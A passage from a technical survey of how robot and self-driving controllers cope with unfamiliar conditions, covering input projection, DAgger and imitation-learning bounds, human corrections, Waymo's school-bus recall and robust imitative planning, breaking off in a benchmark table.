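3. A second network receives $x$ and the planned steering commands $A$, and predicts when the robot will collide. Its weights $w$ are also a random draw, from among those that fit the training data well.
4. After 100 such draws, the program calculates the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predicted time to collision. The robot asks a human for help if $\mu-\beta\sigma$ is less than two seconds.

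A larger $\beta$ makes the robot more cautious. Together, the draws approximate the average

$$p(y\mid x^*,A)=\iiint p(y\mid x,A,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid x^*)\,dw\,dx\,dz,$$

where $y$ is the predicted outcome and $\mathcal D$ the training data.

Several replacements are better than one because they show which differences matter. If the walls are a strange colour, the decoded images may show various familiar colours, but the predicted collisions are the same for all of them, so the spread of predictions stays small. If the decoder turns a strange obstacle into a different object each time, the predictions vary widely and the robot asks for help. The method assumes that the same underlying factors, such as the positions of walls and obstacles, produce both familiar and unfamiliar images, and that an encoder trained only on familiar images can extract those factors from unfamiliar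 ones.

McAllister and colleagues tested the method on a small car in three settings. In simulation, they gave a known layout new wall and floor textures, and then placed traffic cones among the objects the car had trained with. The third test used recordings from a real remote-controlled car, with about 53,000 short movements in one building for training and 29,000 in another for testing. They combined the projector with four collision predictors and measured the share of crashes averted when the car drove without help for a given share of the time:

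| Collision predictor, real car | 50% autonomous: alone | 50%: with projection | 90% autonomous: alone | 90%: with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 89.6% | 91.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Random weights (Bayes by Backprop) | 83.2% | 89.1% | 56.3% | 56.1% |
| Random dropout of units | 82.0% | 88.9% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Single network | 85.3% | 87.5% | 50.7% | 50.8% |

Projection improved results by 2 to 7 percentage points when the car asked for help half the time. At 90% autonomy, the more useful setting for a working robot, it made almost no difference and slightly worsened three of the four predictors. In the simulated test with new textures, it improved all four.

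These results are also open-loop, because the cars in the recordings did not steer by the substituted images. The scoring assumed that a human who took over would always prevent the crash. The tests show that projection can improve collision warnings, but not that a robot can drive safely on substituted images.

### Translating everything into one plain rendering

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm picks objects out of a tray. A learned model turns any view of the tray into a plain, standard rendering, which the paper calls canonical, and the robot acts on that rendering.

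James and colleagues train the translator on matched pairs of simulated images. At each time step, they freeze the scene and render it twice. The randomised version has random lighting and random textures from a set of over 5,000 images. The canonical version has fixed lighting and uniform colours for the tray, the background and each segment of the arm, while the objects to be grasped keep their textures. A generator network learns to convert the randomised version into the canonical one. Its loss penalises differences between its output and the true canonical image, and includes an adversarial term, like the one in image translation, to keep the output sharp. The generator also predicts the depth and object type at each pixel as auxiliary tasks.

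Neither the generator nor the grasping policy trains on real images at this stage. Domain randomisation prepares the generator for real photographs, so the policy only has to learn grasping. Unlike CycleGAN, the generator is trained with a known correct output for every image.

Each robot made 102 attempts to grasp objects that had appeared in neither the simulated nor the real training:

| Training in simulation | Success with no real grasps | After 5,000 real grasps | After 28,000 real grasps |
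|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical images, no translator | 21% | 30% | – |
| Mild randomisation of the policy's images | 37% | 85% | – |
| Heavy randomisation of the policy's images | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| Canonical translation | 70% | 91% | 94% |

All these policies succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation. On the real robots, the projector was most useful when real feedback was scarce. Before any training on real grasps, translation succeeded roughly twice as often as direct randomisation. Its advantage shrank to 6 percentage points and then to 2 as the policies learned from their own successes and failures on the real robots.

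The policy receives the original image together with the translated one, so the method is not a pure projection. The translator sometimes left artefacts around the closed gripper that the policy could not distinguish from small objects. As a result, the policy lost much of its ability to notice an empty gripper and try again. This ability returned after 5,000 real grasps, and James and colleagues attribute the recovery to the original image, from which the policy could learn to take the missing information.

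If a real scene contains something unlike any of the random renderings, the translator is now the network working outside its training distribution. Engineers can sometimes spot the resulting mistake by looking at the translated image, whereas mistakes in a policy's internal features are harder to see.

### Adapting the encoder without an expert

Instead of replacing the image, a controller can adjust how it reads the image. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, divide the policy into an encoder $f$, which extracts features, and an action head, which chooses an action from them. They add a second head $h$, which learns to work out from two successive images which action came between them. The loss for this task, called inverse dynamics, is

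$$L=\big\lVert a_t-h\big(f(x_t),f(x_{t+1})\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the action the robot actually took between images $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$. During training, the network learns from both the reward and this loss. Once the robot is in use there is no reward, but the robot still knows which commands it has sent. After each time step it makes one small adjustment to $f$ and $h$ to reduce $L$, and leaves the action head alone.

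Hansen and colleagues describe this method as online adaptation, since its parameters change during use. It fits better here because no expert or reward supplies new information about the correct action. The action head keeps the responses it learned in training, so the updated encoder can help only by producing features on which those responses work. The method in effect projects features instead of images, and the projector continues to learn.

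On a real robot arm, over 25 runs per condition, the method raised the success rate for pushing a cube across a patterned tablecloth from 64% to 88%. Under moving disco lights, the rate rose from 72% to 84%. Policies trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 64% and 68% of runs, respectively. On the easier task of reaching a point on the tablecloth, both approaches succeeded in 80% of runs.

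The tablecloth also increased friction, so the first result partly reflects adaptation to changed dynamics. In a separate simulated test, Hansen and colleagues changed the object's mass, size and friction, the arm's position and the speed of its movements together. Adaptation raised success from 48% to 76%. A fixed policy trained without the inverse-dynamics task reached 56%, so adaptation gained 20 points over the better of the two fixed policies. An image translator has nothing to correct when only the physics changes, but the inverse-dynamics loss responds to such a change because it links images to commands.

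Whether adaptation helps depends on the auxiliary task. In a maze game, Hansen and colleagues compared inverse dynamics with a task in which the network recognises whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Adaptation with the rotation task improved the score in all four altered mazes. Adaptation with inverse dynamics lowered it in all four, and under new lighting the score fell from 239 to −460. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task has to depend on the same features as the main one. Without a reward, the program could not detect that its adjustments were making it worse, much as a wrong alignment cannot be detected from unlabelled data during training.

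### Editing images for general-purpose robot models

Interest in run-time projection has grown with vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models are expensive to retrain, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the input instead.

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) describes a system that removes distracting objects from the image. A general vision-language model, GPT-4o, lists the objects that are irrelevant to the task, and a segmentation program finds their pixels. The system then blurs each irrelevant object in turn and measures how far the robot's planned movement changes. If the change exceeds 2 millimetres, an image-editing program paints over the object with a plausible background.

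In a toy kitchen, a model called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered this by 40%. Selective editing restored the original rate, but removing every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo's training images contained clutter, so an unnaturally tidy kitchen was also unfamiliar. A projector has to produce images like those in the training data, which may not give the clearest view of the task.

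With OpenVLA, a much larger model, clutter reduced a perfect success rate by 40% and editing recovered 20 to 25%. GPT-4o often overlooked the pot lids on the stove. The tests used 15 or 30 trials per method. All the scenes were static, and the researchers chose distractors that did not obstruct the robot's path, so deleting the wrong object could make the task fail but could not cause a collision with an object the robot no longer detected. The edits also took about two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

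*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that must avoid objects that may be in its way. The robot proposes several movements, uses a world model to predict the camera images each would produce, and asks a vision-language model to choose a safe one. The world model was trained in a kitchen without boxes, kettles or pressure cookers. When such objects appeared, they became distorted or vanished from its predictions within a few frames, and the vision-language model approved a movement that would have hit one of them.

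The solution uses the distortion as a warning sign. GPT-4o compares the first predicted frame with the fifth and lists objects that have disappeared. The system removes those objects from the current image, predicts the future without them, and pastes them back into every predicted frame at the right depth. If the predicted arm passes through a pasted object, the checker rejects the plan. In ten trials per method, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% and the collision rate fell from 40% to 10%. The sample is small, and the test scenes were not quite unknown, because the team had adjusted the network that turns predictions into images using 80 recordings from the test kitchen, some of which showed unfamiliar objects.

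Several 2026 projects use projection to handle a camera that has been moved. *Homeward* (2026) reconstructs the view from the old camera position and passes it to the unchanged policy. It needs one clean reference image from that position, a geometric model of the robot and the camera's original calibration, but no calibration at the new position. *GS-VLA* (2026) represents the scene as a cloud of small three-dimensional blobs, redraws it from the old viewpoint, and reports that this recovers a substantial part of the lost performance for several policies and sets of tasks. Older methods needed seconds to minutes of training for each scene, but *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites newer networks that produce the view in a single pass, fast enough to use while the robot is operating.

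Projection works well when the camera has moved, because geometry largely determines what the old camera would have shown. But the projector has to make up any surface that the old camera could see and the new one cannot. *GS-VLA* limits this problem by assuming that the camera has moved only a little. *StageCraft* (2026) avoids made-up content by changing the scene. It identifies which distracting objects to move out of the way before the policy starts.

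### Fog, a costume and a roundabout

These experiments give some idea of how projection would work on the road. Suppose the car from the earlier examples, trained in clear weather among right-angled junctions, enters thin fog. The edges of the road are faint but visible, so the projector can restore their usual contrast, and the car steers round the bend as it would on a clear day. This is the best case for projection, and the simulated tests with new wall textures are the closest evidence that it can work.

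Thicker fog, however, hides parts of the scene. If a broken-down car stands beyond the visible range, the image does not show it, and the projector fills the gap with what was usual in training, probably an empty road. The clear image also removes the only cue for the policy to slow down. The foggy and clear states are no longer close in the bisimulation sense, because driving on at the same speed can have very different results in the two states. A safer design would restore the contrast for steering but use the original image to limit the speed.

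Next, a person in a large carnival costume steps into the road. The training images included pedestrians, but none of this shape or colour. McAllister and colleagues expect their encoder to filter out features that varied little in training and the decoder to replace them with familiar ones. This replacement makes a black ceiling harmless, but it can also remove the person from the decoded image.

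Experiments with robot arms show that generative networks make both kinds of mistake. The translator of James and colleagues added marks that could pass for objects in the gripper. The world model of Chen, Wei and colleagues deleted obstacles and, in one case, the green pepper the robot was supposed to pick up. In both systems, a network had to generate something its training had not prepared it for. However, a world model predicts future images rather than translating the current one, and neither experiment involved traffic.

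Sampling many replacements offers some protection. Suppose 10 of 100 decoded images keep the person and predict a collision in 1 second, while the other 90 show an empty road and predict one in 5 seconds. The mean is 4.6 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.2, so under the rule of McAllister and colleagues the controller calls for help if $\beta$ is above about 2.2. If all 100 images show an empty road, the standard deviation is 0 and the controller doesn't call for help at any value of $\beta$. In an example from their simulation, uncertainty rose when an unfamiliar traffic cone came into view. The sampled images can therefore preserve signs of an unknown obstacle, though the example does not show how often they fail to do so.

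At the roundabout, the projector may produce a sharp, realistic picture of the wrong situation, because the most similar familiar scene is an ordinary crossroads. Suppose traffic drives on the right and the car needs to take the road on its left. It would turn left across the middle of a crossroads, but at a roundabout it has to turn right and go round to the third exit. A policy that receives a picture of a crossroads will plan the left turn, into the central island or against the traffic. Every sampled crossroads leads to the same plan, so the predictions agree and the controller appears confident.

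A better measure of closeness could show that no familiar scene is close enough, but it could not provide the manoeuvre that the controller lacks. Filos and colleagues gave one controller the exact state of the scene from the simulator, and it still completed none of its 50 runs through roundabouts.

### Why there is no guarantee, and what a distance alarm can do

Filos and colleagues claim without proof that projection has no guarantee under arbitrary shifts, but a short argument shows that they are right. If two countries use the same unfamiliar sign, one to mean "stop" and the other to mean "go", a projector that receives only the image must treat the sign the same way in both, so the car will do the wrong thing in one of them. More data from the training domain would not prevent this error.

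The argument applies to any controller that relies only on the image and its earlier training, including one trained with domain randomisation. It therefore gives no reason to prefer randomisation to projection. It does support Filos and colleagues' preference for feedback, because the car needs outside information, such as a local rule book or a driver's instruction. For restricted shifts, projection can have a conditional guarantee, like the limit of $2\epsilon$ for states within bisimulation distance $\epsilon$. But engineers cannot check that condition for a new input, just as they cannot measure the last term of the Ben-David bound without real answers.

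One safeguard is an alarm that goes off when the original input is too far from its replacement. Projection always returns some familiar input, however poor the match, and a limit on the distance allows the controller to reject it. If the projector turns a wide roundabout into a narrow crossroads, many pixels change, which has a good chance of triggering the alarm.

However, the alarm has the same faults as its distance measure. In the example with 10,000 pixels, clearing thin fog changes the image by 2,000, while deleting the pedestrian changes it by only 50. Any limit high enough to allow driving in fog is therefore too high to detect the deletion.

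McAllister and colleagues tested an alarm of this type, which measures how improbable an image is under their generative model. Its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably. When the real car drove itself half the time, the alarm averted only 23.6% of crashes, whereas asking for help at random moments should avert about half. Adding the alarm to the single collision predictor reduced the share of crashes averted at 80% autonomy from 64.9% to 35.5%, even though the researchers had tuned the combined rule for the best results on other data.

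Chen, Wei and colleagues compared their method with a distance alarm that rejects any combination of image and plan too far from the world model's training data. The alarm kept the collision rate at 10%, as low as with their own method, but the robot did not complete the task in any of its ten trials. The unfamiliar objects were in view from the start, so an alarm triggered by unfamiliarity alone was likely to keep the robot from moving.

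## Online adaptation: learning from an expert's corrections

Unlike projection, a person who knows a manoeuvre can teach it to a controller that lacks it. The original argument for online adaptation, though, concerned the shift that an imitating controller causes through its own mistakes, not fog or roundabouts.

### Why pure imitation drifts

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. For a car, the penalty might be 1 whenever it is off the road and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a controller trained on an expert's recordings has a probability $\epsilon$ per step of choosing a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits.

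Until its first mistake, the controller is exactly where the expert would be, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. From then on the recordings guarantee nothing, and in the worst case all $T-t+1$ remaining steps cost 1. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\epsilon .$$

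One factor of $T$ arises because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. The looser bound $T^2\epsilon$ also holds if $\epsilon$ is only an average over the steps.

For $T=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because the total cost over 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000. The danger is still real, because a car that stays in the ditch after its first mistake has a 63% chance of ending up there within those steps, and the expected cost is about 368.

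Most mistakes are less final. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare drives in which the controller takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest. Raising $t$ by one gives the controller one more decision. This makes a difference only if the controller disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. Going from $t=0$, where the expert does all the driving, to $t=T$, where the controller does, gives

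$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon ,$$

where $J$ is now the expected total cost. With $u=5$, the extra cost is at most 5.

In the first bound, however, $\epsilon$ is the controller's error rate in the states the expert visits, while in the second it is the error rate in the states the controller itself reaches. A controller trained only on good driving may have an error rate of 0.001 in the middle of the lane and a far higher one near the edge. The bound improves from 1,000 to 5 only if training makes the error rate as small in the states the controller reaches as in those the expert visits. The improvement also disappears when mistakes are irreversible, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

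### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger reduces the controller's error in the states that it reaches itself. In each round, the expert labels the states that the current policy reaches, and the engineers train a new policy on these labels and all the earlier data. The first policy trains only on recordings of the expert. In the early rounds after that, the expert may still make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't visit only states that a better one would never reach. After $N$ rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

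Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a person supplying the correct steering. Extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart no longer fell off.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A policy trained by ordinary imitation often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings contained no example of getting free. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

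### The no-regret argument

It isn't obvious that this process should settle. Each new policy visits new states, in which it may be wrong again. Ross and colleagues answer this by treating training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the algorithm commits to a policy $\pi_i$ and then incurs the loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$, where $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the error rate of policy $\pi$ in the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. Its average regret is the difference between its own average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight:

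$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)-\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\le\gamma_N .$$

An algorithm is "no-regret" if $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Training on all the data collected so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over all earlier rounds combined. This is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it curves like a bowl, with one lowest point.

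Call the second term $\epsilon_N$. It is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The policies' average error in their own states is then at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. That policy has a small error in the states it reaches itself, which is what the second bound needs. After a number of rounds on the order of $uT$, ignoring logarithms, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

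$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

The kart and Mario controllers were linear models, which suit the convexity assumption, but neural networks generally violate it. The bound above also assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few drives per round, the guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, or 25 million in the example with $T=1{,}000$ and $u=5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the kart needed 15 rounds. The theorem therefore explains why DAgger should work, but it can't be used to estimate how much of an expert's time DAgger takes.

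### When the quadratic growth occurs

The bound $T^2\epsilon$ takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many recordings imitation needs, and found that it often does better than its reputation. They study policies trained to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and is itself one of the candidate policies $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy trained on $n$ recordings loses at most

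$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidates. The reason is that the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an episode falls as $1/n$, however long the episode is, and a departure costs at most $R$. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, 1,000 recordings limit the loss to about 14% of $R$. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ is at most $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

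Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidates, no method can improve on this rate by questioning the expert during training, even when mistakes are easy to correct. The quadratic growth returns if the policy has separate parameters for every time step, which is rare in practice, and can return if the expert acts partly at random. They note that their result may not account for practical complications, such as when no candidate matches the expert.

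Continuous actions are one such complication. A policy can learn a steering angle to within a hundredth of a degree and still almost never match the expert exactly, so a theory that counts exact matches treats nearly every step as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$, even when the expert behaves smoothly and the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away. In the tasks they construct, any method that learns a similarly simple policy from recordings alone can have an error in use of at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the imitation error, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130.

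The proof uses two different machines that both fit the recordings, so the data do not show which one is real. Each machine has an expert that keeps it stable, but the behaviour that stabilises one destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a task, sending no commands led to larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

Simchowitz and colleagues also find that policies that commit to several actions at a time, diffusion policies, and recordings that cover a wide enough range of states can all avoid the problem. If the machine is unstable, though, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case without some interaction. These worst cases are constructed, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with episode length when they trained imitators for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. The theoretical case for corrections is therefore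 strong when the machine is unstable or the recordings are narrow, and weaker elsewhere.

This theory assumes the world is the same in training and in use. If fog arrives after the last round, $\epsilon_N$ was measured in states without fog, so the bound no longer applies. The expert has to return and label the foggy states.

### Labels, takeovers, rewards and preferences

In DAgger, the expert provides labels while the learner stays in control. A planning program can do this easily, but it is awkward for a person. A driver normally turns the wheel, watches the car respond and eases off. If the car doesn't respond to the wheel, or the driver is looking at a recording, that feedback is missing. The driver may then keep turning, so the labels can differ from what the same person would do at the controls.

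In a takeover, a person watching the machine takes the controls when something goes wrong and hands them back afterwards, so the recording contains real driving, including the recovery. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to use takeovers in training robot arms: they steer the robot towards states worth exploring, and they demonstrate recoveries it would be unlikely to find by chance. However, a takeover ends the controller's run, so nobody finds out which states the controller would have reached next.

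A reward contains less information than an expert's correction. It indicates only whether the attempt succeeded, so the robot has to find better actions by trial and error, but its skill is not limited to that of its teacher. The grasping robots of James and colleagues learned this way. HIL-SERL, a widely used method for robot arms, combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers.

A takeover can also serve as a preference, suggesting that the person's action was better than the robot's but not necessarily right. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) treats interventions this way. It keeps the original policy frozen and trains a separate preference model on the interventions, which then guides the policy's choice of actions.

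### Corrections in robot manipulation

Recent work with robot arms suggests that a small number of corrections can help substantially. On four tasks, the frozen policy in *PreferenceFlow* succeeded 69% of the time. Guidance learned from ten intervention episodes per task raised this to 78.5%, and 50 episodes raised it to 90.5%, cutting the original failure rate by more than two thirds. The last ten episodes added only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the first ten.

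Adding demonstrations also brings diminishing returns. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that folds clothes. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160. According to the paper, the remaining failures come from states that only the robot reaches, so more expert demonstrations cannot supply them. Ross and colleagues gave the same explanation for the kart. It is plausible here too, although a limit in the network or its training could also stop the success rate from rising.

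The time people must spend depends on the task. In *Res-HIL* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with human guidance, collecting 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 minutes for inserting a vent and an hour for handling a cable. Supervising the later training takes more time, which several projects try to reduce. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested its method on five real tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module. It reports 8.6% higher average success than HIL-SERL, with 57% fewer human interventions.

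These are short tasks on a bench or in a room, where a failed attempt does little harm and the person can put everything back and start again.

### Do corrections eventually cover every shift?

Filos and colleagues claim that online learning can eventually cover everything. For that to be true, the expert must be available often enough and give correct answers, the policy must be able to represent those answers, the environment must stay stable long enough for the policy to learn them, and the mistakes made while learning must be tolerable.

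Human experts are less reliable than the theory assumes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised simulated robots as they learned three tasks. They tended to step in once progress had stalled, when the robot was already in difficulty. By the study's measure of long-term value, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A method that copies every correction would therefore learn an action equal to or worse than the robot's own in at least three cases out of ten. For this reason, *Q-OIL* treats corrections as soft guidance, and *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* aims to keep poor ones out of the training data.

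If training treats everything before a takeover as acceptable, a late takeover also means that the policy keeps learning the actions that led to the difficulty. On the road, the expert may take over too late to help, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. A controller that calls the expert when it is uncertain, as in the method of Filos and colleagues, can gain some of this time, but only if it detects the problem.

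Even perfect corrections don't help a policy that cannot represent them. In the bound, $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best policy available, and more rounds cannot bring the guarantee below it. Suppose a car has 900 recordings that leave 11 metres for braking on good tyres, and the driver adds 100 that leave 16 metres on worn ones. A policy without memory cannot distinguish the two sets. If it minimises the squared error, it will leave the average, 11.5 metres, which is 4.5 metres too short for the worn tyres.

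If the engineers instead discard the old recordings and train only on the new ones, the policy correctly leaves 16 metres, but it loses its earlier skill, which it will need again when a mechanic fits new tyres. Neural networks are prone to this loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, because all their skills share the same parameters. A month of training on roundabouts alone can damage a car's handling of ordinary junctions, because the training no longer penalises mistakes at junctions.

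DAgger guards against forgetting by keeping all its data, but each round of retraining then takes more computation than the last. If each of twenty rounds adds one lap, training processes 210 laps in total. A few new cases may also have little effect among many old ones unless training gives them extra weight. Whether to keep old data depends on the shift. A car driving in fog will need its clear-weather skills again, but if a motor has permanently weakened, its controller may learn the wrong commands from old recordings. *PreferenceFlow* freezes the original policy, which preserves its skills, although the added guidance can still lead to wrong actions.

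A large fleet that shares its corrections can learn from situations too rare for any single owner's car to learn from. Waymo's robotaxis drove about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That fleet would meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about every five weeks, while a single car driven 12,000 miles a year would meet it once in about 830 years. But a correction helps only from the second occurrence onwards, and the first may kill somebody. This is the case where $u$ is enormous.

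Filos and colleagues' claim is therefore sound for shifts that recur, that the policy can recognise from its inputs, and that an expert can handle in time. A roundabout with a safety driver at the wheel meets these conditions well.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's difficulties with school buses show how corrections reach a commercial fleet and how much of that work is ordinary engineering. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove round the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

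Waymo explains the fault in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, it sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

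In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its vehicles were passing more school buses and found the cause. The company installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Staying stopped for a school bus now takes priority over moving out of its way. In December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

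As far as the filing shows, little of this is policy learning. The new prediction method may well use a trained network, but Waymo does not say so. The rule about priority vehicles, the monitoring that revealed the problem, the diagnosis and the staged installation are ordinary engineering. Waymo describes the main remedy as a change of priorities and does not mention retraining on corrected examples. The fault does resemble forgetting, because an update to one part of the system disrupted behaviour that depended on another part. Engineers need to test old skills after an update, whether they have changed a network or a rule.

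The correction did not end the incidents. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a 20 November memo in which the Austin school district counted five violations since Waymo's 5 November letter. Waymo was still installing the new software for most of that time, so some of those cars may have had the old version. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo, Topka (2025) referred to 19 documented incidents in the city and asked whether the company had a fix. By late January the count was 23, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the district said violations had continued after the recall.

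In early December, Waymo took two cars to a car park in Austin, where the school district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for tests. In a statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company mentioned joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This is the part of the story closest to online adaptation. If Waymo trained the network that recognises active bus signals on these recordings, outside feedback would have widened the range of conditions the network covers. The company said only that it was reviewing what it had learned.

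Learning from corrections assumes that the expert is right, but in an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 the human consulted was wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The answer was advice for a single decision and did not itself change any parameters. But if such answers also become training labels, one wrong answer can affect every later encounter with a bus.

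Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A policy trained to imitate ordinary traffic on that street would have learned to do the same, so the expert must drive better than the average motorist. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. That may be true, but the cars could be better than drivers like these and still pass many buses.

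In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Part of that period fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

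## Deciding when to ask the expert

Online adaptation works only if an expert is available when the controller needs one, and experts have limited time. A safety driver who watches the road throughout every trip can correct most mistakes, but then the automation saves no labour. Most of Filos and colleagues' 2020 study is therefore about how a controller can detect the situations it cannot handle and ask for help only in those.

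### Robust imitative planning

The method relies on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. Engineers often estimate it by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. The networks give similar outputs where data are plentiful, because they are all fitted to the same examples, but their outputs can differ widely where data are sparse.

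Filos and colleagues train an ensemble of $K$ trajectory models. Each model starts from different random parameters and learns from its own random resample of the recorded drives. A plan $y$ is a sequence of future positions for the car. In scene $x$, model $k$ rates the plan by $\log q_k(y\mid x)$, the logarithm of the probability density that the expert would drive that way. Robust imitative planning then chooses

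$$y^*=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k \log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\Big].$$

The first term is the rating from the most pessimistic model. The second is higher for plans that end close to the destination $G$.

Suppose the car reaches an unfamiliar bend, and three models rate three plans that lead equally close to the destination:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
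| Keep speed, turn sharply | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Keep speed, turn gently | −8 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −8 | 4.7 |
| Slow down, turn gently | −6 | −6 | −5 | −5.7 | −6 | 0.2 |

A planner that used only model 1 would turn sharply at full speed, and so would one that used the average rating, a variant that Filos and colleagues also tested. The worst-case planner slows down because no model gives that plan a very low rating.

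The variance of the ratings serves as the alarm:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

The program calculates the variance for the plan it has chosen. Here the variance is only 0.2, so the car would probably carry on without help. It asks for help when the models disagree strongly even about the chosen plan. This test can miss a plan that all the models rate badly. If all three rated the best available plan at −50, the variance would be zero, even though each rating would mean that the plan was very unlike the expert's driving.

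### The CARNOVEL benchmark

To test the planner, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The controllers learn from drives by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a single town. The tasks then test them on road layouts that the town doesn't contain, including hills, roundabouts and turns that aren't right angles. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

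| Planner | Turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic rating | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
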